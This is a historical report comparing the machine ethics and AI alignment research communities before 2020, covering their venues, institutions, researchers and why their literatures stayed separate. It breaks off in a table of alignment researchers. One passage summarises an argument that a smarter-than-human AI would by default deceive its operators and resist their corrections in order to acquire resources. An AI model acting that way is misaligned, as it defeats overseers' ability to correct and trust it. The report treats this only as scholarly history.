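# Where machine ethics and AI alignment research were done and published before 2020, and why the two literatures stayed apart

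## The two research communities and three explanations for their separation

Machine ethics and AI alignment are two fields of research on how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act well. Machine ethics became a named field around 2005, among philosophers and computer scientists who mostly worked at universities. AI alignment goes back to about 2000, when its founders called it Friendly AI, and it developed largely in independent institutes and on the internet. Their questions are closely related, but before 2020 the two fields had mostly different researchers, who worked for different kinds of employer and published in different places.

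### Machine ethics

A standard definition of machine ethics comes from *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 volume edited by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. The Andersons define it as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the ethical dilemmas they meet, so that the machines can make responsible decisions on their own. They distinguish this from ethics for people who use machines, which leaves the ethical burden with the user. In one of their modest examples, a robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medicine, demands to see the empty pillbox and then lectures her, which the Andersons think shows little respect for a competent adult.

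Many in machine ethics use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent, such as an aircraft's autopilot, is a machine designed to avoid unethical behaviour. An explicit ethical agent uses an ethical theory to work out the best action, much as a chess program works out a move. Susan Leigh Anderson regards creating explicit ethical agents as the ultimate goal of machine ethics, though some contributors to the same volume are uneasy about letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

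The Andersons and the computer scientist Chris Armen turned one such theory into an algorithm. Act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best net consequences. For each person affected, their algorithm multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2) by its duration in days and by its probability:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

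The machine computes this sum for every available action and picks the action with the highest sum. Susan Leigh Anderson came to prefer a theory with several duties that can override one another. The theory also includes a rule for settling conflicts between duties, which a machine could learn from particular cases.

Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, traces machine ethics to two texts. J. Storrs Hall's essay "Ethics for Machines" (2000) may be the source of the field's name. The Andersons and Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" in 2004 at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. The philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach are also leading figures in the field. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) begin with driverless trains that might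 have to choose whom to hit. They say they are not futurists, and they write, "Neither will advanced robots enslave or exterminate us". *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) still described machine ethics as in its infancy.

### AI alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky started from the fear that Allen and colleagues dismissed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems that can make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky's employer, the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), published it. Because such a system might improve very quickly, Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the system having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force.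 Yudkowsky described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the account of what a Friendly AI should aim at, and opens with a warning that its terminology is misleading.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a compact later version of the argument in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, written at SIAI's successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system much smarter than people would therefore, by default, have a reason to take resources that people are using, and so to deceive its operators and resist their attempts to change it, even if it had no desire for power itself. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they name three problems: making an agent that reliably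 pursues the goals it has, specifying beneficial goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They propose mostly mathematical research, on topics such as decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

Other leading figures are Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Much of the argument that Soares and Fallenstein use comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

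The contrast between the fields has exceptions. Hall's essay of 2000, a founding text of machine ethics, shares some sources and expectations with early alignment writing. It cites Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, whom Harris groups with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as transhumanists (people who hope to transform the human condition through technology). Hall also expected that machines might become more intelligent than people.

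| Year | Machine ethics | AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Hall, "Ethics for Machines" | SIAI opens |
| 2001 | | *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* |
| 2004 | "Towards Machine Ethics" | *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* |
| 2005 | AAAI symposium on machine ethics | FHI opens |
| 2006 | *Why Machine Ethics?* | |
| 2009 | Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* | The online forum LessWrong opens |
| 2011 | The Andersons' volume | |
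| 2013 | | SIAI becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | | *Superintelligence*; MIRI's research agenda |
| 2018 | Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticise the case for artificial moral agents | The Alignment Forum opens |
| 2019 | Machine ethicists reply | Russell's book *Human Compatible* |

### Unsettled names

Neither field had a fixed name for most of this period. Allen and colleagues give machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics as other names for machine ethics. "Roboethics", which the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined in 2002, included the ethics of the people who design and use robots. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* credits "artificial moral agent", the most popular term in machine ethics, to Wallach and Allen's 2009 book, but the phrase is already in the title of a 2000 journal article by Allen and others. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey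 of the field, avoids the term because what counts as an agent is open to debate.

Among alignment researchers, "Friendly AI" gave way to "alignment" quite suddenly. According to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a forum discussion, MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. One participant remembers Russell suggesting the word, but another asked Russell, who denied coining it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016. A page that Yudkowsky began in 2015 and revised until 2017, *AI alignment*, lists "Friendly AI" and "robust and beneficial AI" as other names for the field. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was still calling a large part of the problem "AI control" in 2016. *Who else prefers AI alignment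 to AI safety*, another forum discussion, cites an earlier academic use, a 2002 AAAI paper by Shapiro and Shachter on "value alignment", which had only 18 citations about two decades later.

The phrase has since spread, and Jha and colleagues find three meanings in current use: doing the task the user sets, not making social problems worse, and not taking over. The earliest uses had the third meaning.

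Here, "machine ethics" means research on giving machines ethical principles or a procedure for reaching ethical decisions. "AI alignment" means research on making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend or value, including all such work since 2000, such as Friendly AI. "AI safety" is a looser term that overlaps with alignment, and "AI ethics" is looser still. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for instance, uses "ethics" to mean work on present harms and social bias, which is a different literature from machine ethics.

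The two fields are closely related on these definitions, so the gap between their literatures needs explaining. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) doubt that anyone has yet shown a fundamental disagreement between machine ethics and value alignment. They point out that a machine aligned with human values would count as an artificial moral agent by the standards of machine ethics.

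### Where research appears, and what it earns

In peer review, other experts, usually several and anonymous, judge a paper before an editor or committee accepts it. The venue affects how much review a paper gets, how quickly it is published, how many people can read it and how much credit its author can claim when applying for a job. The table shows the usual pattern, which has many exceptions.

| Venue | Review before publication | Speed | Access | Career credit |
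|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Referees, often over several rounds | Months to years | Often by subscription | High in most disciplines |
| Major computer science conference | Several reviewers, against a deadline | Months | Often free | High in computer science, low elsewhere |
| Symposium | The organisers choose | Weeks | Participants, sometimes a published report | Low |
| Edited book | The editors invite or choose; the publisher may consult readers | A year or more | Buyers and libraries | Moderate in philosophy, low in computer science |
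| Technical report | Up to the organisation, often none from outside | Immediate | Usually free | Low |
| Preprint | Light screening | Days | Free | Low until a journal or conference accepts it |
| Forum post | None; comments come afterwards | Immediate | Free | Close to none |

Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, explain that other disciplines rely on journals to certify a paper, whereas in many parts of computer science acceptance at a leading conference certifies it just as well. *A Guide for New Program Committee Members at Theoretical Computer Science Conferences* (2021) gives an acceptance rate of around 30% for the more prestigious theory conferences. *A Revised Publication Model for ECML PKDD* (2012), a proposal to reform a European machine learning conference, collects complaints that conference committees work under too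 much time pressure to referee carefully and that high rejection rates favour cautious, incremental papers over new ideas.

Interdisciplinary researchers can also have trouble publishing the same work in two fields. Halpern and Parkes report that some leading biology journals would not accept work that had already appeared at a computer science conference, and they suggest that interdisciplinary authors might write two versions of a paper, one for each community. Machine ethics drew on both philosophy and computer science, so a joint paper could easily earn full credit for only one of its authors.

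A symposium is much easier for a newcomer to enter. For its *2026 Fall Symposium Series* (2026), AAAI recommends the format for new communities in emerging fields, expects 40 to 75 people at each meeting, and leaves two weeks between the paper deadline and the organisers' decisions. The 2005 arrangements may have differed in detail. AAAI later publishes some of these symposia as technical reports.

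Alignment researchers often published first and took comments afterwards. MIRI released Soares and Fallenstein's paper as its own technical report, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) sent readers to another page to discuss it. In the LessWrong thread *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader reported a missing full stop, which MIRI corrected, and also objected that nobody could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. A referee might have raised the same objection, but a referee can hold a paper back until its authors answer. Halpern and Parkes doubted that open comments could replace formal review, because the people whose opinions matter most are busy and only an odd assortment of papers would get any attention.

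### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is disciplinary training. Researchers cite what their teachers taught them to read, and they may not recognise a contribution that uses other methods. If training separated the groups, their reference lists should differ even when they publish in the same venue. If the lists quickly converge there, training was a weak barrier. Knoks and Slavkovik report that machine ethicists have mostly used logic and drawn on moral philosophy, but that a newer group typically overlooks the philosophy and tries to build moral agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. This difference in reading among researchers on the same topic supports the training explanation only weakly, because the trend is recent and the newcomers have more in common than their training.

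Academic status is another possible explanation. Editors, reviewers and readers may discount work by people without a degree or a university post, and *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* in Scientific American notes that Yudkowsky never attended college. If status matters, the same text should be received differently depending on the author's name or employer. Showing that professors get more citations than outsiders would not be enough, because they also write different papers. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that the leading machine learning conferences usually hide authors' names from reviewers. This leaves less room for bias against outsiders than in an edited book, where the editor knows whom they are inviting, although bias could still affect who reads and cites a paper after publication.

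Peer review might have kept the literatures apart. If so, some papers should have been rejected, or never submitted because their authors expected a poor fit, and the gap should narrow once both groups face the same review or none. Journals rarely disclose whom they reject and have no record of papers that were never submitted, so the evidence has to come largely from what authors say about their own choices.

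The three explanations can apply at once. Suppose a self-taught author sends an essay on superintelligence to a philosophy journal, and a referee rejects it because it ignores the journal's literature. Training explains the missing references, peer review explains the rejection, and status may explain why the editor didn't ask for a second draft.

Funding is another possible cause of the separation. SIAI relied partly on donations, and a researcher whose salary comes from donors has less need of journal articles, whatever referees might think of them. Vocabulary may also have contributed, since a search for "machine ethics" will not find a paper that only mentions "Friendly AI". Differing views of the danger may matter more than either. Jha and colleagues show how far such views can divide people who use the same word. Researchers worried about misinformation want language models to make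 fewer false statements, while those worried about a takeover may object because the same change makes the models more competent. Similarly, someone who expects a machine to deceive its operators may see little use in a program that weighs up duties for a care robot.

Any of these causes could also produce separate reference lists and a shortage of submissions, so the predictions about training and peer review cannot fully isolate the effects of either. The effect of status is easier to test separately, because an experimenter can change the name on a paper without changing its vocabulary or its account of the danger.

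## Where machine ethicists worked and published

Most founders of machine ethics had university posts, and they published mainly in journals, magazines and books with editors and referees. But much of the early work received only light review, and a small group organised the meetings, edited the special issues and wrote the articles.

### The symposium of 2005

The best early record of the field is the report of the AAAI symposium on machine ethics, held from 4 to 6 November 2005 in Arlington, Virginia. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired the symposium. It was one of eight that AAAI ran that weekend, and others covered the semantic web and AI in care for the elderly.

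AAAI leaves the choice of papers for a symposium to its organisers. Bill Hibbard's *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, which he put online, shows that there was some reviewing that year. He had been offered only a poster for a paper on superintelligent machines. The programme included two papers by the chairs.

AAAI issued the papers as technical report FS-05-06, which was its normal practice. MindRACES, a project on anticipation in robots and animals that held another of the eight symposia, also announced proceedings in the AAAI Technical Report Series. A founding document of machine ethics was therefore a technical report, like MIRI's research agenda of 2014. The two differ in degree, because the symposium's organisers chose mostly other people's work and AAAI is a scholarly society with members across the discipline, whereas MIRI published its own staff. Neither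 report went through the repeated refereeing required for a journal article.

The papers varied widely. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos designed a household robot that would maximise human well-being. The robot would use two Bayesian networks, which model how probable some facts are given others, to track the person's health and the state of the home. A decision network would assign values to the possible outcomes, and a Markov decision process, a standard method of planning under uncertainty, would find the best course of action.

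Torrance's *A Robust View of Machine Ethics* set out a reason to doubt that machines could have moral duties, and offered no program. On the view Torrance examined, only beings that can feel have moral status, and only organisms can feel, so even a very humanlike robot has neither rights nor duties. Torrance also described a difficult case for this view, in which a ski resort lets a computer decide each day whether a slope is safe to open. People might hold the computer accountable for a bad decision even though nobody thinks it has interests of its own.

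In *Moral Intelligence for Human and Artificial Agents*, Pană thought human morality was too vague to program and proposed an invented moral code for both people and machines. The philosopher Thomas Powers considered machines that follow rules of duty in *Deontological Machine Ethics*. Duffy and Joue discussed social robots.

AAAI (2005) lists nineteen titles and a preface but does not name the authors. The names for fourteen of the papers come from reprints, citations and the authors' own pages. The table gives the posts these authors held in 2005 or soon afterwards.

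| Subject of paper | Authors | Post | Discipline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and common sense | Rzepka, Araki | Information science, Hokkaido | Computing | Program using text statistics |
| Nature and importance of the field | Moor | Philosophy, Dartmouth | Philosophy | Classification |
| Asimov's laws of robotics | S. L. Anderson | Philosophy, Connecticut | Philosophy | Argument |
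| Two ethical theories | M. Anderson, S. L. Anderson, Armen | Computer science, Hartford; philosophy, Connecticut | Both | Programs |
| Bottom-up and top-down design | Wallach, Allen, Smit | Bioethics, Yale; philosophy of science, Indiana; a consultancy | Mixed | Comparison of strategies |
| Utilibot | Cloos | None given | Robotics | Robot design |
| Moral principles and particular cases | Guarini | Philosophy, Windsor | Philosophy | Neural network |
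| Moral intelligence | Pană | Politehnica, Bucharest | Philosophy | Argument |
| Social robotics | Duffy, Joue | Digital media, East London (Duffy) | Robotics | Discussion |
| Rules of duty | Powers | Philosophy, Delaware | Philosophy | Argument |
| Moral status of robots | Torrance | Social and health research, Middlesex | Philosophy | Argument |
| Two models of ethical reasoning | McLaren | Human–computer interaction, Carnegie Mellon | Computing | Programs that compare cases |
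| Logic of obligation | Arkoudas, Bringsjord, Bello | Cognitive and computer science, Rensselaer; US Air Force laboratory | Both | Automated proof |
| Utilitarian robots | Grau | Philosophy, Florida International | Philosophy | Argument |

Philosophers wrote seven of the fourteen papers, computer scientists and roboticists wrote three, and mixed teams wrote three. Cloos, who named no employer, wrote the other. Six papers presented a program or a design for one, and eight made arguments, classifications or comparisons. Judging by their titles, the five papers outside these fourteen were mostly arguments too, and one concerned the legal status of a "nonbiological machine".

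Thirteen of the fourteen papers had at least one author at a university. None of their 21 authors worked for SIAI, which was by then five years old.

The tally shows that machine ethics had both philosophers and computer scientists from the start. This counts against a simple version of the training explanation, in which philosophers went into machine ethics and computer scientists into alignment. Method did not follow discipline closely either, since Guarini, a philosopher, used a neural network, while two roboticists wrote a discussion. If training kept alignment researchers out of machine ethics, the difference in training must have been narrower than that between philosophy and computing.

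### Journals, magazines and books

Machine ethics had a scattered literature before the symposium. Wikipedia's article on machine ethics traces the phrase to Mitchell Waldrop, who used it in AI Magazine in 1987, thirteen years before Hall's essay. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, asked what top-level instructions a free-ranging robot should have. He presented the paper at a workshop in Florida and then expanded it for an MIT Press book.

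In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" in the Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence. They discussed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers about morality from a person's.

Machine ethics first reached a much better venue than the symposium in July/August 2006, with a special issue of IEEE Intelligent Systems, a refereed magazine for engineers. The Andersons edited the issue. It added hardly anyone to the field, because its eight main articles all came from people who had written for the symposium: Allen, Wallach and Smit; Moor; Guarini; McLaren; Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello; Powers; Grau; and the Andersons with Armen.

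IEEE sold the magazine by subscription, but a free copy of the article by Allen and colleagues is on Allen's website. In 2009 the magazine published another article on robot ethics, *Beyond Asimov*, in which Murphy and Woods proposed replacing Asimov's laws with three laws of responsible robotics. The first law puts the duty on the people who deploy a robot.

Other symposium papers led to separate journal articles. Susan Leigh Anderson's became *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007) in AI & Society. Pana's led to *Artificial Intelligence and Moral intelligence* (2006), which developed the same theme in tripleC, a free online journal.

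Two philosophy journals were also important. In 2005, Ethics and Information Technology published an article on artificial life and moral agents by Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, and another by Allen, Smit and Wallach on ways of designing an artificial moral agent. In Minds and Machines, which later published alignment articles too, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent could be morally accountable without having a mind. The Andersons' report on the symposium appeared there in 2007, the same year they wrote for AAAI's AI Magazine.

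Some of the editors belonged to the circle. Moor edited Minds and Machines from 2001 to 2010, and Floridi succeeded him. The philosopher Eric Dietrich edited the Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence. All three contributed to the Andersons' Cambridge volume. Overlap like this is common in a small field, and it does not show that anyone's work was reviewed leniently. But a machine ethicist, unlike an author from outside the circle, could expect a submission to reach someone who already took the subject seriously.

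Two books from university presses followed. Oxford University Press published Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* with a cover date of 2009. According to Wikipedia, the book cites about 450 sources, of which about 100 dealt with major questions of machine ethics, so Wallach and Allen had to build most of their case from other literatures.

The Cambridge volume of 2011 had five parts, on the nature of machine ethics, its importance, objections to it, ways of doing it and its future. Ten of the fourteen symposium papers in the table had an author who also appeared in the book. Anderson and Anderson also brought in newcomers, such as the computer scientist Drew McDermott and the sociologist Sherry Turkle. The book included long-range speculation too, in Hall's chapter on the ethics of self-improving machines. A machine ethics book could therefore cover alignment's central subject, at least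 when an author already known to the field wrote about it.

### Later symposia and robotics conferences

Machine ethicists kept holding symposia long after the field had a name. In July 2012 two societies, one for AI and one for computing and philosophy, held a joint congress in Birmingham, England, to mark the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. One of its symposia, The Machine Question, had thirteen papers and four posters. David Gunkel, from a communication department, and Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance, from computer science departments, organised it and reviewed the submissions. Gunkel and Bryson disagreed about whether AI could be a moral subject.

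Most of the papers were about whether machines could be moral agents or deserve moral consideration. One was about whether a military drone could be a moral agent, and another was about who is responsible for what automated weapons do. The posters included Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012) and a piece by Mark Waser on safety and self-improving machines. Waser's title was the closest to alignment. Hibbard's work in 2005 was also presented as a poster, but two cases are too few to show a pattern, and Waser may have asked for a poster.

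AAAI came back to the subject in 2016 with a spring symposium, *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents*. Its papers ranged from the liability of autonomous systems to the ethics of a dialogue agent that is part human and part machine.

Roboticists had their own series of meetings. Veruggio, who coined "roboethics", organised a symposium in Sanremo in 2004, and workshops followed at the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The 2007 workshop in Rome included *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, in which Matthias Scheutz and Charles Crowell, from the computer science and psychology departments at Notre Dame, used their own experiments to show how readily people treat robots as if they were people, and warned that someone could exploit this tendency. For the 2009 workshop in Kobe, the organisers invited papers on jobs, children and elderly people, legal liability,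 prostheses, warfare and nuclear waste cleanup. Much of that concerns the conduct of people who build or use robots, so only part of roboethics counts as machine ethics.

By 2017, the main conference on human–robot interaction, held that year in Vienna, included work on machine ethics. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), presented there, dealt with the ethics of designing robots that live and work among people.

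Machine ethics experiments also appeared at robotics conferences. In 2014 Alan Winfield's group at Bristol reported on a small robot with a simple rule to keep "humans", played by other robots, from falling into a hole. The robot reliably saved a single human heading for the hole. When two approached at once, it sometimes saved one, but in 14 of 33 trials it hesitated so long that both fell in.

In March 2019 the Proceedings of the IEEE, one of the best-known journals in electrical engineering, published a special issue on machine ethics. It put the field before far more engineers than a symposium could. Winfield edited the issue with Katina Michael, Jeremy Pitt and Vanessa Evers. In it, the Andersons and Vincent Berenz described an eldercare robot that chooses its actions using principles learned from cases, and Stephen Cave and colleagues at Cambridge examined the risks of machine ethics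 itself.

### Posts and training

The careers of eight leading figures show the same mixture of disciplines as the symposium.

| Person | Training or earlier career | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Anderson | Doctorate, Connecticut | Computer science, Hartford |
| Susan Leigh Anderson | Doctorate, University of California, Los Angeles | Philosophy, Connecticut |
| Colin Allen | Doctorate in philosophy, University of California, Los Angeles | History and philosophy of science, Indiana |
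| Wendell Wallach | Founded two computer consulting companies | Bioethics centre, Yale |
| James Moor | Doctorate in history and philosophy of science, Indiana | Philosophy, Dartmouth |
| Selmer Bringsjord | Doctorate in philosophy, Brown | Cognitive science and computer science, Rensselaer |
| Ronald Arkin | Doctorate in computer science, Massachusetts | Computing, Georgia Tech |
| Alan Winfield | Doctorate in engineering, Hull; co-founded a communications company | Robotics, University of the West of England |

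All eight had a university affiliation. Four trained as philosophers and three in computing or engineering. Wallach came from business, yet he published a book with Oxford and became a leading figure in the field. But he had a Yale affiliation and usually wrote with Allen, a professor, so his case doesn't show how an independent author would have fared with the same work.

Work in machine ethics often suited neither the journals and university presses that count in philosophy nor the selective conferences that count in computer science. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with the Andersons, lists their main publications in the field. The list begins with a 2004 AAAI workshop on the organisation of software agents and continues with the symposium, the two magazines, *Minds and Machines* and the Cambridge book. The journal article and the book would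 have counted in Susan Leigh Anderson's philosophy department. In Michael Anderson's computer science department, the most useful item was probably a paper on MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical ethics, which they presented with Armen in 2006 at a refereed conference on applications of AI. Their record includes no paper in a leading general ethics journal or in the main programme of a leading AI conference.

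Powers (2023) lists two affiliations at Delaware, one in philosophy and one in an interdisciplinary science and engineering laboratory. After presenting the work on duty at the symposium, Powers published it in IEEE Intelligent Systems in 2006 and in an IEEE robotics magazine in 2011. Engineers were the right readers for it, but a philosophy department may not have known how to judge those venues.

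Spending several years on machine ethics was less risky for some of its leading figures than for a junior philosopher, because they had already made their names elsewhere. Moor was well known for work on computer ethics, and Allen for work on animal minds. The biographical note to Anderson and Anderson's 2010 Scientific American article, *Robot Be Good*, describes Susan Leigh Anderson as a professor emerita.

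Ethicists and AI researchers also had to make concessions to each other. Anderson and Anderson told ethicists that a program leaves no room for vagueness, and told AI researchers to defer to ethicists on what counts as acceptable behaviour. Allen and colleagues noted that philosophers had rarely worried about whether anyone could apply their theories mechanically. Machine ethics was no more welcome in robotics at first. Cloos complained that "the sub-discipline of morality does not exist" in that field.

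Grants came largely from public bodies, some of them military. The National Science Foundation supported the Andersons' work around the time of the symposium. In the late 2010s it also funded a three-year project, on which Arkin worked, about robots that must reconcile judgments based on different ethical theories. The US Army funded Arkin's earlier research on whether robots could obey the laws of war. GCN (2014), a trade publication for government technology staff, reported that the Office of Naval Research was funding a project under Scheutz on robots that make simple moral decisions. In one of Scheutz's scenarios, a robot carrying medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier and has to choose between delivering the medicine and helping the soldier. Funders with robots to deploy had more reason to pay for research on problems like that than on machines that did not exist.

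### Keeping a distance from science fiction

In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson recalled that at the turn of the century most people thought machine ethics was "firmly in the realm of science fiction". In response, the Andersons "purposefully limited the scope" of their research to "immediate, pragmatic concerns", hoping to convince scientists that the need was real. He added that superintelligence might also move from fiction to fact, and that people who had given no thought to how such machines should treat them would probably have little say in it.

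This recollection came some twenty years later, but it suggests that academic status attached to subjects as well as people. Even professors with secure posts found that their topic was considered suspect, and they avoided the neighboring topic, which was more so. An outsider who wrote about superintelligence would then have been at a disadvantage both as an outsider and because of the subject, and could not have told from a rejection which had mattered.

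Allen and colleagues gave a different reason in 2006, and there is no cause to doubt their sincerity. They did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were "real or illusory", and they preferred to reason from small steps in existing technology. In their example, Allen had driven from Texas to California, and a credit card company's computer blocked a fuel purchase almost 2,000 miles from home because the card showed no purchases along the way. An employee had to remove the block by telephone. They asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

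They knew the futurist literature. They cite Kurzweil and Moravec on whether machines will become sentient, and admit disagreeing among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind. They describe fears of a takeover by a superior AI and of endlessly reproducing nanobots as partly far-fetched, but as illustrations of what poor design might lead to. They propose keeping the public informed and reassuring people that engineers have anticipated the problems. An alignment researcher would have objected that nobody could honestly give that reassurance.

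The Andersons came closer to the alignment question in 2007, when they considered the worry that a machine might start out ethical and later act for its own advantage. They replied that people may have evolved to favour themselves, but designers could create machines without that tendency. This reply addresses selfishness as the source of the danger, but not the argument Soares and Fallenstein later made, in which a machine takes resources because they help with almost any goal, selfish or not.

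In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) directly criticised futurists who believed in a coming "technological singularity", a sudden passage to superhuman machine intelligence. Allen wrote that they assume too much, starting with the idea that intelligence is fundamentally computation, and that the techno-optimists among them expect such machines to be friendly. One reader replied in the comments that no serious AI researcher expected friendliness. Yudkowsky did not, having argued since 2001 that it would take deliberate design. Allen's criticism of the optimists therefore did not apply to the people whose work was closest to machine ethics.

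An editorial in Philosophy Now, for an issue on machine morality with articles by Moor and Torrance, described the aims of machine ethics in words that alignment researchers might have used. It predicted that the subject would mainly be about making sure that autonomous systems are safe and "that their actions reflect human values".

### Informal writing

Machine ethicists also wrote informally. Winfield kept a blog, and Wallach and Allen used theirs to publicise *Moral Machines*, share calls for papers and comment on the news. In November 2008 the Daily Telegraph reported that the Pentagon had hired a British scientist to help build robot soldiers that would not commit war crimes. Allen replied on the blog that the story greatly exaggerated the work of an outside consultant to a Navy-sponsored report, and named the report's real authors.

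The blog also carried scholarly replies that a journal would have needed months to print. That same month the Andersons used it to object to the way *Moral Machines* described their research. They said the book changed the meaning of "principles" from one sentence to the next in order to refute Susan Leigh Anderson. They also corrected its account of MedEthEx, which took its duties from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics, not from the philosopher W. D. Ross as the book had said.

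Some of this writing later went into formal publications. A blog post of 7 November 2008 described a panel on machine ethics at an AAAI symposium on eldercare, where the speakers showed the video of the pillbox robot. Three years later, Anderson and Anderson used the example in almost the same words in the introduction to their Cambridge volume.

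## Where alignment researchers worked and published

Alignment research began on mailing lists, and in its first decade most of it appeared on websites that the researchers or their friends ran. The first alignment institute had no link to a university. But by 2016 some alignment researchers had posts at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, so the usual description of them as outsiders fits only part of the field.

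### SIAI and MIRI

Yudkowsky founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. According to MIRI's own history, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. Over the next three years Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would not automatically share human values, and SIAI made that problem its main subject.

SIAI did much besides research. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists Flare, a programming language that SIAI launched in 2001 and cancelled in 2003, and the Singularity Summit, a public conference that SIAI helped run from 2006 to 2012. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded MIRI, understood that SIAI had for several years mainly written for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted the Summit. Technical research became SIAI's main work only in 2013. An organisation with those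 priorities had little need for journal articles, so the shortage of such articles before 2013 is weak evidence that journals were rejecting SIAI's work.

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on mathematics and held week-long workshops on logic and probability. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a guide for donors, calls MIRI the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI. It describes MIRI's work as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. By that description, MIRI worked on different topics from university mathematicians as well as from machine ethicists.

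### Universities and companies

FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Bostrom opened it in 2005, and its staff studied many large risks to humanity besides AI. Like SIAI, FHI published its own reports. Its *Archived Papers* lists a survey of global catastrophic risks by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom as report 2008-1. The last report in the series, Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), is an oral history of the institute.

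The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford, but not everyone at the university considered its subjects respectable. In its closing statement, FHI said that its topics had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats the institute's complaint of "administrative headwinds" from the faculty. This is FHI's side of the dispute, and the freeze came after the period this report covers, but the remark about the margins refers to earlier years.

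Three more centres opened between 2012 and 2016. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who also donated to SIAI, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others started the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent non-profit that made research grants. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

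These centres shared people and ideas. In a survey of research topics for grant applicants, FLI thanked Russell and Tegmark for work on its research priorities, and Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda. The survey therefore combined a professor's list of problems with an independent institute's list.

Two AI companies, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, also employed alignment researchers. Some moved between the two. Geoffrey Irving, for example, led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, according to *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of a new journal.

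| Institution | Founded | Home | Main outlets before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAI / MIRI | 2000 | Independent, funded by donors | Own reports, LessWrong, later arXiv |
| FHI | 2005 | Philosophy, Oxford | Books, journals, own reports |
| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | Journals, reports |
| FLI | 2014 | Independent, funded by donors | Open letters, website |
| CHAI | 2016 | Computer science, Berkeley | Machine learning conferences |
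| DeepMind | 2010 | Company, owned by Google from 2014 | Machine learning conferences, arXiv, blog |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Non-profit, with a for-profit arm from 2019 | arXiv, machine learning conferences, blog |

### Training and posts

| Person | Training or earlier career | Main post before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No degree | SIAI, later MIRI |
| Nick Bostrom | Doctorate in philosophy, London School of Economics | FHI, Oxford |
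| Carl Shulman | Philosophy, Harvard; law, New York University | SIAI, later MIRI; FHI |
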